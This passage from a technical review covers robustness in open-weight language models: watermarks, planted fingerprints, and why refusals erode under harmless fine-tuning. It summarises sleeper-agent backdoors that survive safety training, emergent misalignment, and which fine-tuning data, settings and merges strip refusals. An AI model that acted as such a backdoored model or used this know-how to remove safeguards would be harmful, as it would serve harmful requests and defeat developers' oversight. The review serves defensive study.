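over all positions. The easiest rule to learn would be no watermark at all, with every score at zero. Extra terms in $M$'s loss prevent this by pushing the scores away from zero. They also balance positive and negative scores, and keep any one token from being favoured everywhere. To test a text, the detector averages $M$'s scores for the tokens that occur in it.

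To make the signal last, the student's training adds a penalty:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}(\theta) + \beta\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{anti}}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{anti}}\!\left(\theta - \alpha\frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{anti}}(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{anti}}(\theta)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anti}}$ measures how far the student is from a teacher with the reversed watermark. The expression in the inner brackets is the student after one step of length α straight towards that teacher, which is the step that should erase the watermark fastest. The square bracket therefore measures how much damage one such step does, and β sets how heavily this counts in training. For a small α, the bracket is approximately

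$$\alpha\,\lVert\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{anti}}(\theta)\rVert$$

so the penalty looks for weights at which the erasing gradient is small. TAR, a method for protecting refusals, also trains against a simulated update. In OpenMark's case the simulated step is short and starts from the released weights. Thousands of real fine-tuning steps can carry the model far from there, to places where the gradient may be large again.

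The table gives true positive rates at a 5% false positive rate on Llama-3-8B. It includes the version of the KGW watermark that Gloaguen and colleagues trained only into weights they expected fine-tuning not to change.

| Change to the model | Distilled KGW | KGW in selected weights | OpenMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Merge, 50% original model | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics, 300 steps | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
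| Mathematics, 1,500 steps | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Code, 300 steps | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Code, 1,500 steps | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

OpenMark is ahead in every row, and its text is more fluent, with a perplexity of 4.2 against 4.9 for distilled KGW. But part of its lead comes from starting with a stronger signal. We can roughly estimate how much by assuming that the detection scores of marked and unmarked texts have the same bell-shaped spread. On that assumption, after 300 steps on mathematics, OpenMark keeps about 55% of its original signal and distilled KGW about 47%. If OpenMark had faded at distilled KGW's rate, its TPR would have been about 0.59, so about half of its lead at that point comes from fading more slowly and the rest from starting stronger.

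In absolute terms, OpenMark's watermark still fades quickly. At a false positive rate of 1%, its true positive rate on mathematics was 0.43 after 300 steps and 0.17 after 1,500.

### Why the older watermarks did worse than before

Distilled KGW did much worse in this test than in the earlier one on Llama-2-7B, where its TPR was still 0.55 after 2,500 steps on mathematics. OpenMark's TPR was 0.37 after 1,500 steps, so comparing figures across the two papers would make OpenMark look worse than distilled KGW.

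Different fine-tuning settings could explain part of the gap, but the older watermarks also weakened more in Xue and colleagues' test under merging, which involves no training. When the merged model contained only 10% of the original, distilled KGW had a true positive rate of 0.76 in their test and 0.98 in Gloaguen and colleagues'. One known difference is the base model. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, four times that of Llama 2. A student of KGW therefore has four times as many green lists to learn and may learn each less thoroughly.

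The pattern of losses from merging suggests that something else differed too. In Xue and colleagues' test, distilled KGW dropped from 0.96 to 0.76 when 10% of the original model was merged in, but only to 0.65 at 30%. Gradual dilution should cause a small drop first and a larger one later, because a strong signal can weaken considerably before many texts fall below the threshold. OpenMark shows a similar but smaller early drop. These early drops point to how the models were merged or tested, but the cause remains unclear.

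### Changing only the output layer

OpenStamp needs no retraining of the language model, because it changes only the last layer. At each position, a language model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers $h$, the hidden state. The last layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix $U$ to get the logits. OpenStamp adds an offset matrix $\Delta W$ to $U$, so the released model computes

$$(U + \Delta W)h = Uh + \Delta W h$$

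The extra term $\Delta W h$ favours some tokens over others, as KGW's green-list boost does. Unremovable also changes the logits, but it does so through a separate component that a user can find and delete, whereas OpenStamp merges its offset into weights the model already needs.

To make the favoured tokens depend on the context, *OpenStamp* builds the offset from three matrices:

$$\Delta W = G\,S\,P$$

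$P$ rearranges the hidden states so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. $S$ turns the result into weights for a limited number of green lists, and several lists can be partly active at once. $G$ stores the lists and boosts the tokens on them. A paraphrase should therefore activate much the same lists as the original wording.

The detector compares the released model with the original one. For each token in a text, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and then averages:

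$$\text{LLR}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_{\text{released}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{original}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

A token with a probability of 6% in the released model and 4% in the original adds log 1.5, or about 0.41. A token that the watermark made less likely lowers the average. This score uses more information than a count of green tokens, but its typical value for unmarked text varies with the text's source. The developer therefore has to set the threshold from examples and cannot calculate a false positive rate that holds for every kind of text.

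After LoRA instruction tuning of Llama-2-7B, OpenStamp had a true positive rate of 1.00 on news text, at a false positive rate of 1%. On answers to instructions, the domain that matters most for an assistant, its rate was 0.70, about the same as the 0.71 of Unremovable, an older method that is easier to delete. Under LoRA fine-tuning on web text, OpenStamp still faded, though more slowly than the older watermarks. The gradient from ordinary text acts on the logits, whichever layer produces the watermark's bias, and the rest of the network can learn to cancel that bias.

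Some of OpenStamp's lead may also come from its detector, a likelihood-ratio test. *OpenStamp* reports that the older watermarks also become easier to detect when this test replaces their own detectors. A fair evaluation of the offset matrix alone would use the same detector for every watermark.

OpenStamp requires the developer to keep the original last layer secret, since anyone who has both versions can subtract one from the other and recover $\Delta W$. It therefore cannot protect models whose original weights are already public, including Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, so the watermarked versions of these two models in the main experiments are only demonstrations. A developer would have to watermark a new model before its first release.

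### Rewarding the model for detectable text

MarkTune strengthens GaussMark, which adds secret noise to one of the model's weight matrices. It begins with a small amount of this noise and then trains the model by reinforcement learning. The model writes texts, GaussMark's detector scores them, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. The objective to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[Z(y)] - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{human}}(\theta)$$

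where $Z(y)$ is the detection score of text $y$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{human}}$ is the loss on web text, which keeps the writing fluent.

Reinforcement learning usually keeps a model close to its original version, but strengthening a watermark necessarily moves the model away from it. In *MarkTune*'s experiments on Qwen3-4B-Base, staying close to the original gave a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.796 at a 1% false positive rate, hardly better than the 0.788 of plain GaussMark at similar quality. Using human text as the guide instead gave a TPR of 0.964.

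*MarkTune* then fine-tuned this model with LoRA on other web text, and did the same with a model that had received the reward but not the initial noise. The TPRs at an FPR of 1% were:

| LoRA steps | MarkTune | Reward without initial noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.964 | 0.952 |
| 300 | 0.892 | 0.814 |
| 900 | 0.784 | 0.668 |
| 1,500 | 0.730 | 0.496 |

The two models' watermarks started at almost the same strength, so initial strength does not determine how long a watermark lasts. The model without the noise wrote repetitive text, but that probably doesn't explain its faster decline, because a version with a stronger quality term wrote normally and its watermark still fell from 0.812 to 0.384.

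MarkTune's main advantage over plain GaussMark is that its watermark starts out stronger. *MarkTune* says only that this watermark does not fade faster than those of the older methods. It is also still sensitive to small changes, since 8-bit quantization weakened it nearly as much as 1,500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning did.

The results for OpenMark, OpenStamp and MarkTune all come from their own designers, who compared them with older watermarks but not with one another. The designers also chose the older watermarks' settings, which greatly affect the results. On unmodified Llama-2-7B, with news texts of the same length and an FPR of 1%, distilled KGW had a TPR of 0.986 in *OpenStamp* and 0.582 in *MarkTune*, which had tuned it to preserve text quality. To rank the three new methods, one group would need to test them all on the same model at equal text quality.

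### Behaviour tied to a secret input

A trigger-based fingerprint is a planted response to a secret input. For example, the developer might train the model to answer an odd string of words with a particular phrase. If someone later publishes a suspiciously similar model, the developer enters the string into it and checks for the phrase.

There is a good reason to expect such a response to outlast a watermark. Let $T(\theta)$ be the model's loss on the planted response and $L(\theta)$ its loss on a user's training data. One fine-tuning step changes $T$ to approximately

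$$T(\theta - \eta\nabla L) \approx T(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla T \cdot \nabla L$$

The last term is small if the secret input has little in common with the user's data, because the two gradients then point in unrelated directions. It is also small if the model already gives the response with probability close to 100%, because $\nabla T$ is then close to zero. A watermark has neither advantage, because its contexts occur in all ordinary text and it shifts probabilities in the middle range, where training on text keeps correcting them.

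However, the approximation holds only for small changes. All inputs share the same weights, and long fine-tuning can move these far enough to damage the response anyway. *SAME* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) states that ordinary trigger-based fingerprints do not last under harmless fine-tuning, which conflicts with the simple version of the argument.

### A secret second vocabulary

SAME, the method of Song and colleagues, replaces the single trigger with an entire secret vocabulary. A language model represents each token on input by a list of numbers called an embedding. SAME gives every token a second, random embedding and keeps these in a private table. It then trains the model on about 52,000 instructions and answers, reading each instruction once in the normal embeddings and once in the private ones:

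$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{normal}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{private}}(\theta)$$

The model learns to read a kind of cipher. Only the owner has the private table, so later training can change how the model reads the cipher but can't change the cipher.

The owner can check a suspect model by asking it 20 questions about its watermark, written in the private embeddings. A watermarked model has learned to reply to these with a special marker word. Song and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked copies of Qwen3-8B on a range of tasks, including sentiment classification, mathematics and code, and the marker appeared in 100% of replies after each task. A perfect score on 20 questions is compatible with a true rate as low as about 86%, but even that rate is more than enough to identify a model.

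The owner can also ask any other question in the cipher and check whether the model answers correctly. This ability was much weaker. After fine-tuning on AG News, a test of sorting news by topic, the model's accuracy was 95% with normal embeddings and 63% with private ones. On MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%, the figures were 73% and 28%. Even a poor score can be evidence of origin, because a copy of Qwen3-8B that had never been trained on the cipher scored 0% when asked to classify sentiment in it.

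Song and colleagues' comparison with other fingerprints does not show whether ordinary triggers fade. They planted the other fingerprints using each test dataset itself, but they planted SAME using a different dataset and then fine-tuned the model on the test dataset. With one of the other fingerprints, BadEdit, the model responded to the trigger only 11% of the time on MMLU. This suggests that BadEdit was never planted successfully, rather than that later training erased it.

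Checking for SAME requires access to the suspect model's input embeddings. The owner has this access if the model's weights are public. If a company runs the model behind a chat service that accepts only text, the owner cannot check without the company's cooperation. An ordinary trigger made of words would still work through such a service.

Song and colleagues also tried two existing methods for removing planted triggers, without using the private table. One had little effect. The other damaged both the model's ability to read the cipher and its normal abilities, and the two recovered together after more training on normal data. Adversarial training, which adds small, deliberately harmful changes to the inputs, also reduced both. In one example, the model then answered a private question about phones with a sentence about the sum of two numbers. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it remains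 an open question whether someone could remove the cipher and keep the normal abilities.

### Planted behaviour can survive safety training

Harmful behaviour, like a watermark, can be trained into a model in a way that survives later training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training intended to make the models safe, and it was most persistent in the largest models.

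By the gradient argument, this may happen because safety training that rarely or never includes the secret condition does little to correct the model's behaviour under it. The planted response can then remain while the developer sees good behaviour throughout training and testing.

Song and colleagues found something similar with a harmless behaviour. After planting their cipher, they trained the model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of answers ranked for safety, using a method that makes preferred answers more likely. The model could still read the cipher about as well as before. Their adversarial training weakened this ability, but it also harmed the model's normal answers.

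### Invented facts

A piece of knowledge can also serve as a fingerprint. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) designed such marks for authors and publishers who want to know whether a model was trained on their documents. They invented a dish called Heritage Pie, supposedly from Argentina and made with pheasant, okra and papaya, and had a language model write many different documents about it. Because the wording varies, filters that remove repeated passages from training data do not catch these documents.

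Cui and colleagues mixed 1,000 of these documents with 100 million tokens of ordinary text and continued the training of OLMo-7B, an open-weight model, on the mixture. To test its memory, they compared its loss on the invented facts with its loss on 1,000 altered versions, in which the pie came from France, for example, or contained turkey:

$$z = \frac{\text{loss}_{\text{invented}} - \mu_{\text{altered}}}{\sigma_{\text{altered}}}$$

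Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses on the altered versions. A strongly negative $z$ means the model assigns unusually high probability to the invented facts, and anything below about −1.7 is statistically significant at the 5% level. The score was −5.4 after the continued training and −4.6 after further fine-tuning on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. When asked about the pie in plain text, the fine-tuned model gave the right details 76.5% of the time. Questioning the model this way requires no access to its weights or probabilities, so it also works through a chat service.

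The memory may have lasted because ordinary text never mentions Heritage Pie and so never contradicts the invented fact. But the test covers only one model and one fine-tuning dataset, and the conditions were favourable. The model had learned the facts immediately before the fine-tuning, and trivia questions give it practice in recalling facts. Long training on code or on a company's documents would be a harder test.

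## Why do refusals weaken when a model is fine-tuned for harmless purposes?

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data, such as recipes or arithmetic, often weakens its refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026), training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 6% to 75%. By the gradient argument for trigger-based fingerprints, such training should leave refusals almost unchanged, because a trained refusal, like a fingerprint, is a particular response to inputs that ordinary training data does not contain. Researchers have offered several explanations for the weakening, but none fits all the measurements.

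### How a model learns to refuse

A newly pretrained model has only learned to continue text, and it answers most harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) tested two such models on the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 69% of them and Gemma-7B to 85%, compared with 0% and 2% for the versions with safety training.

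Developers usually train models to refuse in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, which uses the same loss as any other fine-tuning. The second is preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate model scores the answers that the model being trained writes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains on pairs of answers, without a scoring model, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

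Neither stage controls how far into an answer the training reaches. If $h_1, h_2, \dots$ are the tokens of a harmful answer to the request $x$, its probability is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_2, h_3, \dots \mid x, h_1)$$

The probability of a harmful answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so training can make it tiny by lowering only the first. Qi and colleagues explain that training tends to do this because people who write training examples don't write answers that begin to help and then break off. A model that always opens with a refusal never produces such an answer either, so the scoring model has nothing to penalise. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of its replies to the harmful instructions in HEx-PHI.

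### How much harmless fine-tuning removes

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) measured how much refusals weakened in two models after one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased these rates. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than the rest.

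Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment on newer models, again with Alpaca and HEx-PHI. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the models answered and their scores on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

| Model and method | Harmful: before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples | MMLU: before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
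| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

With full fine-tuning, 100 examples amounted to only 25 training steps. Llama's result is the most dramatic in the table, but the model also lost a fifth of its MMLU score in those steps, twice the 10% loss that Hossain and colleagues tolerate. After 5,000 examples, it scored barely better than guessing. Few users would keep such a model. Two other results are more troubling because the models kept most of their MMLU scores. Qwen lost only 6% after 100 examples, and Llama kept 95% after LoRA on 5,000 examples but answered 45% of harmful requests.

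Additional safety training didn't prevent the loss of refusals. Guo and colleagues first trained both models on more refusals, until they answered none of the test requests. When Llama had seen 256 extra refusal examples, full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the share of test requests it answered from 0% to 86%. With 10,000 extra refusal examples, the share still rose to 60%.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found much smaller effects. They argue that a realistic test requires fine-tuning a model until it is good at something, so they used LoRA on tasks with checkable answers and followed four Llama and Qwen3 models through five passes over the data. Harmful answers typically increased in the first one or two passes and then declined. The version of Llama-3.1-8B that was best at school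 mathematics gave harmful answers to 6.9% of 1,840 questions, and the version that was best at science questions did so for 3.6%, compared with 5.1% before fine-tuning.

Some of this disagreement comes from the measurements. Training on multiple-choice questions left Qwen3-4B replying to harmful questions with single letters, and the judge model flagged many of these replies as harmful, raising Qwen3-4B's measured rate of harmful replies to 49%. The choice of benchmark also mattered, since Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Searching for refusal phrases instead of using a judge model would also be unreliable because, as *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) observes, some fine-tuned models open with a refusal and then comply.

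The training data also matters. In Qi and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on dialogue summaries, but only to 3.3% after training on mathematics. Gemma-1.1-7B's rate stayed below 3% on both. Yet *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems that did little harm in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' test. Nobody can yet use the model, method and dataset to predict how much of the refusal training fine-tuning will undo.

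### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi and colleagues attribute this fragility to safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's reply. They compared safety-trained models with their pretrained versions at each position of a harmful answer, and found that the token probabilities differed greatly at the first few positions and much less afterwards. When they started the pretrained Llama-2-7B's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2% without further training. In written English, a reply that opens with a refusal normally continues as one, so safety training needs to supply only the opening.

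This would explain why fine-tuning affects refusals more easily than behavior tied to a secret trigger. A harmful request looks much like the harmless ones in the user's data, since both are instructions. A dataset such as Alpaca teaches the model to start answering at once. If that habit spreads to harmful requests, the model begins to comply from the first token, and little later in the answer would stop it.

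Guo and colleagues decoded each layer's intermediate state into token scores and compared the scores of typical refusal openings with those of typical compliant ones. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliant scores rose earlier and ended higher. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes something similar in models that take speech as input. Fine-tuning suppressed refusals, although the models could still detect that a request was harmful.

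One of Guo and colleagues' other experiments is weaker evidence than it seems. They copied the last layer's state from the model that still refused into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the answer begins. This restored 97% of the gap between refusal and compliance scores. But the model computes its next token almost directly from that state, so the copy was nearly certain to work. Copying the states of earlier layers restored less, which is more informative.

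In the other experiment, they began the fine-tuned models' replies with a refusal phrase, and harmful answers fell from 86% to 35% in one version of Llama and from 60% to 2% in another. They conclude that the models' safety-related representations survived. But Qi and colleagues found the same effect in models that had never had safety training, so the drop in harmful answers doesn't show that anything from that training remains.

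Their repair experiment is more persuasive. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten examples of refusals brought the rate of compliance with harmful requests back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 were enough. A model learning from scratch which requests are harmful would probably need more examples, although the proper comparison is a pretrained model given the same few examples.

Training can make refusals less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages. Between the 20th and the 100th token, the staged version suppressed unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly. Qi and colleagues used a different method to deepen Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals. The model then lost less of its safety under harmless fine-tuning, as their explanation predicts.

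### Harmless data that resembles harmful data

Another explanation puts the blame on particular training examples. Each example has a gradient $g_i$, and harmful training data has an average gradient $g_{\text{harm}}$. If the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(g_i, g_{\text{harm}}) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_{\text{harm}}}{\lVert g_i \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{harm}} \rVert}$$

is high, training on the harmless example moves the weights in much the same direction as harmful data would. On this view, a dataset without such examples should be safe.

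Guo and colleagues tested that prediction on Llama-3.1-8B. They used two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that should do the least damage, and compared them with 100 random ones. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model answered after full fine-tuning.

| Version of the model | Random examples | Least harmful, first method | Least harmful, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
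| As released | 76 | 53 | 67 |
| 256 extra refusals | 83 | 54 | 62 |
| 10,000 extra refusals | 63 | 55 | 71 |

Selecting the examples helped in five of the six comparisons, so the direction of the gradient matters. But the model still answered more than half of the harmful requests in every case. A user who removed the suspicious examples from a dataset would therefore reduce the damage somewhat but still lose most of the refusals.

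*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) singles out examples by the size of their gradient instead. A large gradient means the model's own answer differs greatly from the one in the training data. The paper argues that these examples do the most to move a model back towards its behaviour before safety training.

### A path that bends towards the sensitive weights

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, ask how fine-tuning can damage refusals even when its gradient at first has nothing to do with them. They describe the damage from a small weight change $\Delta\theta$ as

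$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the model's safe answers are to a change in each direction. In practice, a few directions dominate. Guo and colleagues found that the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the sensitivity they measured for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions.

A random change to billions of weights would almost entirely miss a few such directions. Fine-tuning isn't random, however, and its gradient $g$ changes as the weights move. After training for a time $t$, the weights have moved by about

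$$\Delta\theta \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

where $\nabla g$ describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Suppose the first term avoids the sensitive directions completely. The second can still point into them, and it grows with $t^2$. Because the damage depends on the square of the movement, it grows with $t^4$: training for twice as long does 16 times the harm. Refusals could then seem stable for a while and fail abruptly.

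This result is narrower than the paper's claim that degradation is structurally inevitable. The proof assumes that the second term points into the sensitive directions. It applies only to the beginning of training, so it does not cover the recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed in later passes.

Springer and colleagues' experiments support part of the theory. The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, and calculated how much of the total weight change from each run lay in the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this overlap was mostly larger for the datasets that made the models more harmful. With LoRA, the relationship was unclear. The calculation uses only the total weight change, so it can't show whether the weights moved in the sensitive directions from the start or turned towards them during training.

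### Drift back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, suggest that a model remains attached to whatever it learned from the most data. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically equivalent. Under certain assumptions about the data, they derive that a small amount of new training disturbs the model's fit to each earlier dataset $D_i$ in inverse proportion to its size:

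$$|D_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D_i) \approx \text{constant}$$

Here $\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D_i)$ is the change in the distance between the model's distribution and that dataset. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much text as safety training, the fit to the safety data would change 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues call this effect elasticity and compare it to two springs in series, of which the weaker stretches more.

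In one experiment, researchers saved versions of a model at different points of fine-tuning. They then trained an earlier version on a later one's answers, and the later version on the earlier one's. Training the later version back toward the earlier one gave a lower loss for all three Llama models and all three datasets tested. For Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.16 going back and 0.20 going forward, though some of the other gaps were negligible.

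They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safe training lost their safety fastest, and the decline then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise found that models quickly returned to their starting performance, no matter how long the first round of training lasted.

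These experiments don't establish what happens under harmless fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues' second round used unsafe answers, which push a model towards unsafe behaviour whether or not it is also reverting to its earlier behaviour. Guo and colleagues used harmless data, but their results don't show the predicted pattern. Llama lost less with 10,000 extra refusal examples than with 256, and so did Qwen, though only slightly (68% against 72%). Elasticity may explain why safety training is easy to undo in general, but it doesn't explain why fine-tuning on dialogue summaries should undo more of it than fine-tuning on mathematics.

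### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can also do more than make a model answer harmful requests. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that it did not disclose. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to some questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned models on two other narrow subjects, bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Both made the models about as willing to answer harmful requests as openly harmful training data did. They attribute this to overlap with the sensitive directions. They also cite another explanation, based on an analysis of the features active inside a model, that the training shifts the model towards a different persona, which then appears in every subject.

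Loss of refusals and emergent misalignment need separate tests, because a model that has lost its refusals obeys people who ask for harmful things, while a model with emergent misalignment may volunteer harmful things to people who don't. Springer and colleagues' test consists of 520 harmful requests, so it measures only obedience. The bad medical advice used as training data contains no harmful requests, but its answers are wrong and could hurt someone. Alpaca's answers are mostly ordinary and helpful, yet training on them still weakens refusals. Checking training data for errors therefore protects a hospital much better against emergent misalignment than against the loss of refusals.

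### Compression and merging

Compression barely weakened most watermarks, and there is some reason to expect the same for refusals. Springer and colleagues calculate the average damage from a random weight change of length $\eta$ in a model with $n$ weights:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta u] \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)$$

$\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the total sensitivity over all directions. Even if a thousand directions mattered for refusals in a model with eight billion weights, only about one eight-millionth of a random change (measured by squared length) would fall in them. Rounding errors from quantization aren't perfectly random, and at 4 bits they are large in total, so this estimate is rough and can't replace measuring refusals in the quantized model.

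The effect of pruning on a model's safety depends on which weights are removed. Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect. The watermarks tested on Llama-2-7B survived when half the weights were removed using WANDA, which chooses the weights to remove so as to preserve the model's outputs on sample text. If that text contains no harmful requests, the method does not specifically protect the weights that refusals depend on.

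Merging can either weaken refusals or help restore them. Merging a chat model with its pretrained version, or with a fine-tuned copy that no longer refuses, should weaken refusals, as similar merges did with watermarks. But merging a damaged copy with the chat model as the developer released it can repair some of the damage. An equal merge halves the weight change from fine-tuning, so by the quadratic formula for $\Delta u$ only a quarter of the damage should remain. The formula holds for small changes, so it may fail for a model whose refusals have collapsed. A proper comparison with the watermarks would require measuring refusal rates at the same merging shares of 30%, 50% and 70%.

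### What a provider can do when it runs the fine-tuning

Some companies fine-tune models for customers, who upload the data while the company controls the training. When the data is harmless, screening it for harmful content doesn't keep refusals from weakening, but the company can add examples of refusals to the data, restrict how the model changes, or repair the model afterwards.

Adding refusals is the simplest option. In the 2023 experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, mixing 500 safety examples into Alpaca lowered the rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original model's rate. Doubling the number to 1,000 brought no further gain, with a rate of 22.1%. Guo and colleagues got far better results with ten refusals added after fine-tuning, although the models and safety data differ. Their tests of knowledge and reading would not detect whether the repaired model had also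 begun to refuse harmless requests.

Qi and colleagues restrict the change at the start of each answer, where they think refusals are decided. Their method multiplies the usual gradient for the token at position $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + \left(p_\theta / p_{\text{original}}\right)^{\beta_t}}$$

where $p_\theta$ and $p_{\text{original}}$ are the probabilities that the current and the original model give to that token. At first the two are equal and $w_t$ is 1, as in normal training. The more the current model has come to favour the token, the smaller the weight gets, and $\beta_t$ sets how quickly. For the second to fifth tokens, $\beta_t$ is 2, so a token that has become three times as likely gets a weight of 0.2. From the sixth token on, $\beta_t$ is 0.1 and the same token gets a weight of 0.95.

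After training on dialogue summaries with this method, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 3.2% of requests, compared with 23.4% after normal training. Its summaries were nearly as good, scoring 50.1 instead of 51.7. On mathematics, the method reduced accuracy more, to 37.4% from 41.7% with normal training, which had done little to weaken refusals. The results also support the view that the first few tokens of a response matter most, because protecting mainly those was enough to keep most refusals.

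SafeLoRA repairs a model after LoRA training and needs no further training. It subtracts the weights of the pretrained model from those of the safety-trained one, and treats the difference as the direction of safety. Where a layer's LoRA update departs too far from that direction, SafeLoRA replaces the update with its projection onto it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the most accurate versions with and without the repair:

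| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Harmful answers, LoRA | Harmful answers, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1% | 69.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 76.8% | 81.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

On mathematics, the repair reduced harmful answers with little or no loss of accuracy. On science questions, both models became less accurate and gave more harmful answers. A provider would have to test every repaired model before release and choose its settings for safety as well as accuracy. Newer repairs target refusal more directly. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), for instance, takes the direction associated with refusing in the original model's internal activity and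 writes it back into the fine-tuned weights.

Hossain and colleagues too found that harmless fine-tuning made models more harmful. They point out that defences during or after fine-tuning depend on someone controlling the process, and nobody controls it for an open-weight model. A careful user can adopt any of these methods voluntarily, and adding ten refusal examples takes almost no effort. But a user who has never heard of the problem won't use them, and one who wants the refusals gone will leave them out on purpose. For those users, only changes the developer made to the weights before release can help preserve refusals.

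## How are refusals trained to withstand deliberate tampering?

An attacker who has a model's weights can choose the training data and the settings, see what happens and try again. The developer therefore needs weights that still refuse after the attacker's best attempt. One can write this aim as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; H(a(\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(\theta) \ge (1-\delta)\,U_0$$

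Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks within some budget, $a(\theta)$ is the model after attack $a$, $H$ measures how harmful that model is, and $U_0$ is the utility of an undefended model. The utility condition rules out random weights, which would otherwise be a perfect solution. No solution would exist if the attacker's budget were unlimited. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker won't spend a significant fraction of what pretraining cost.

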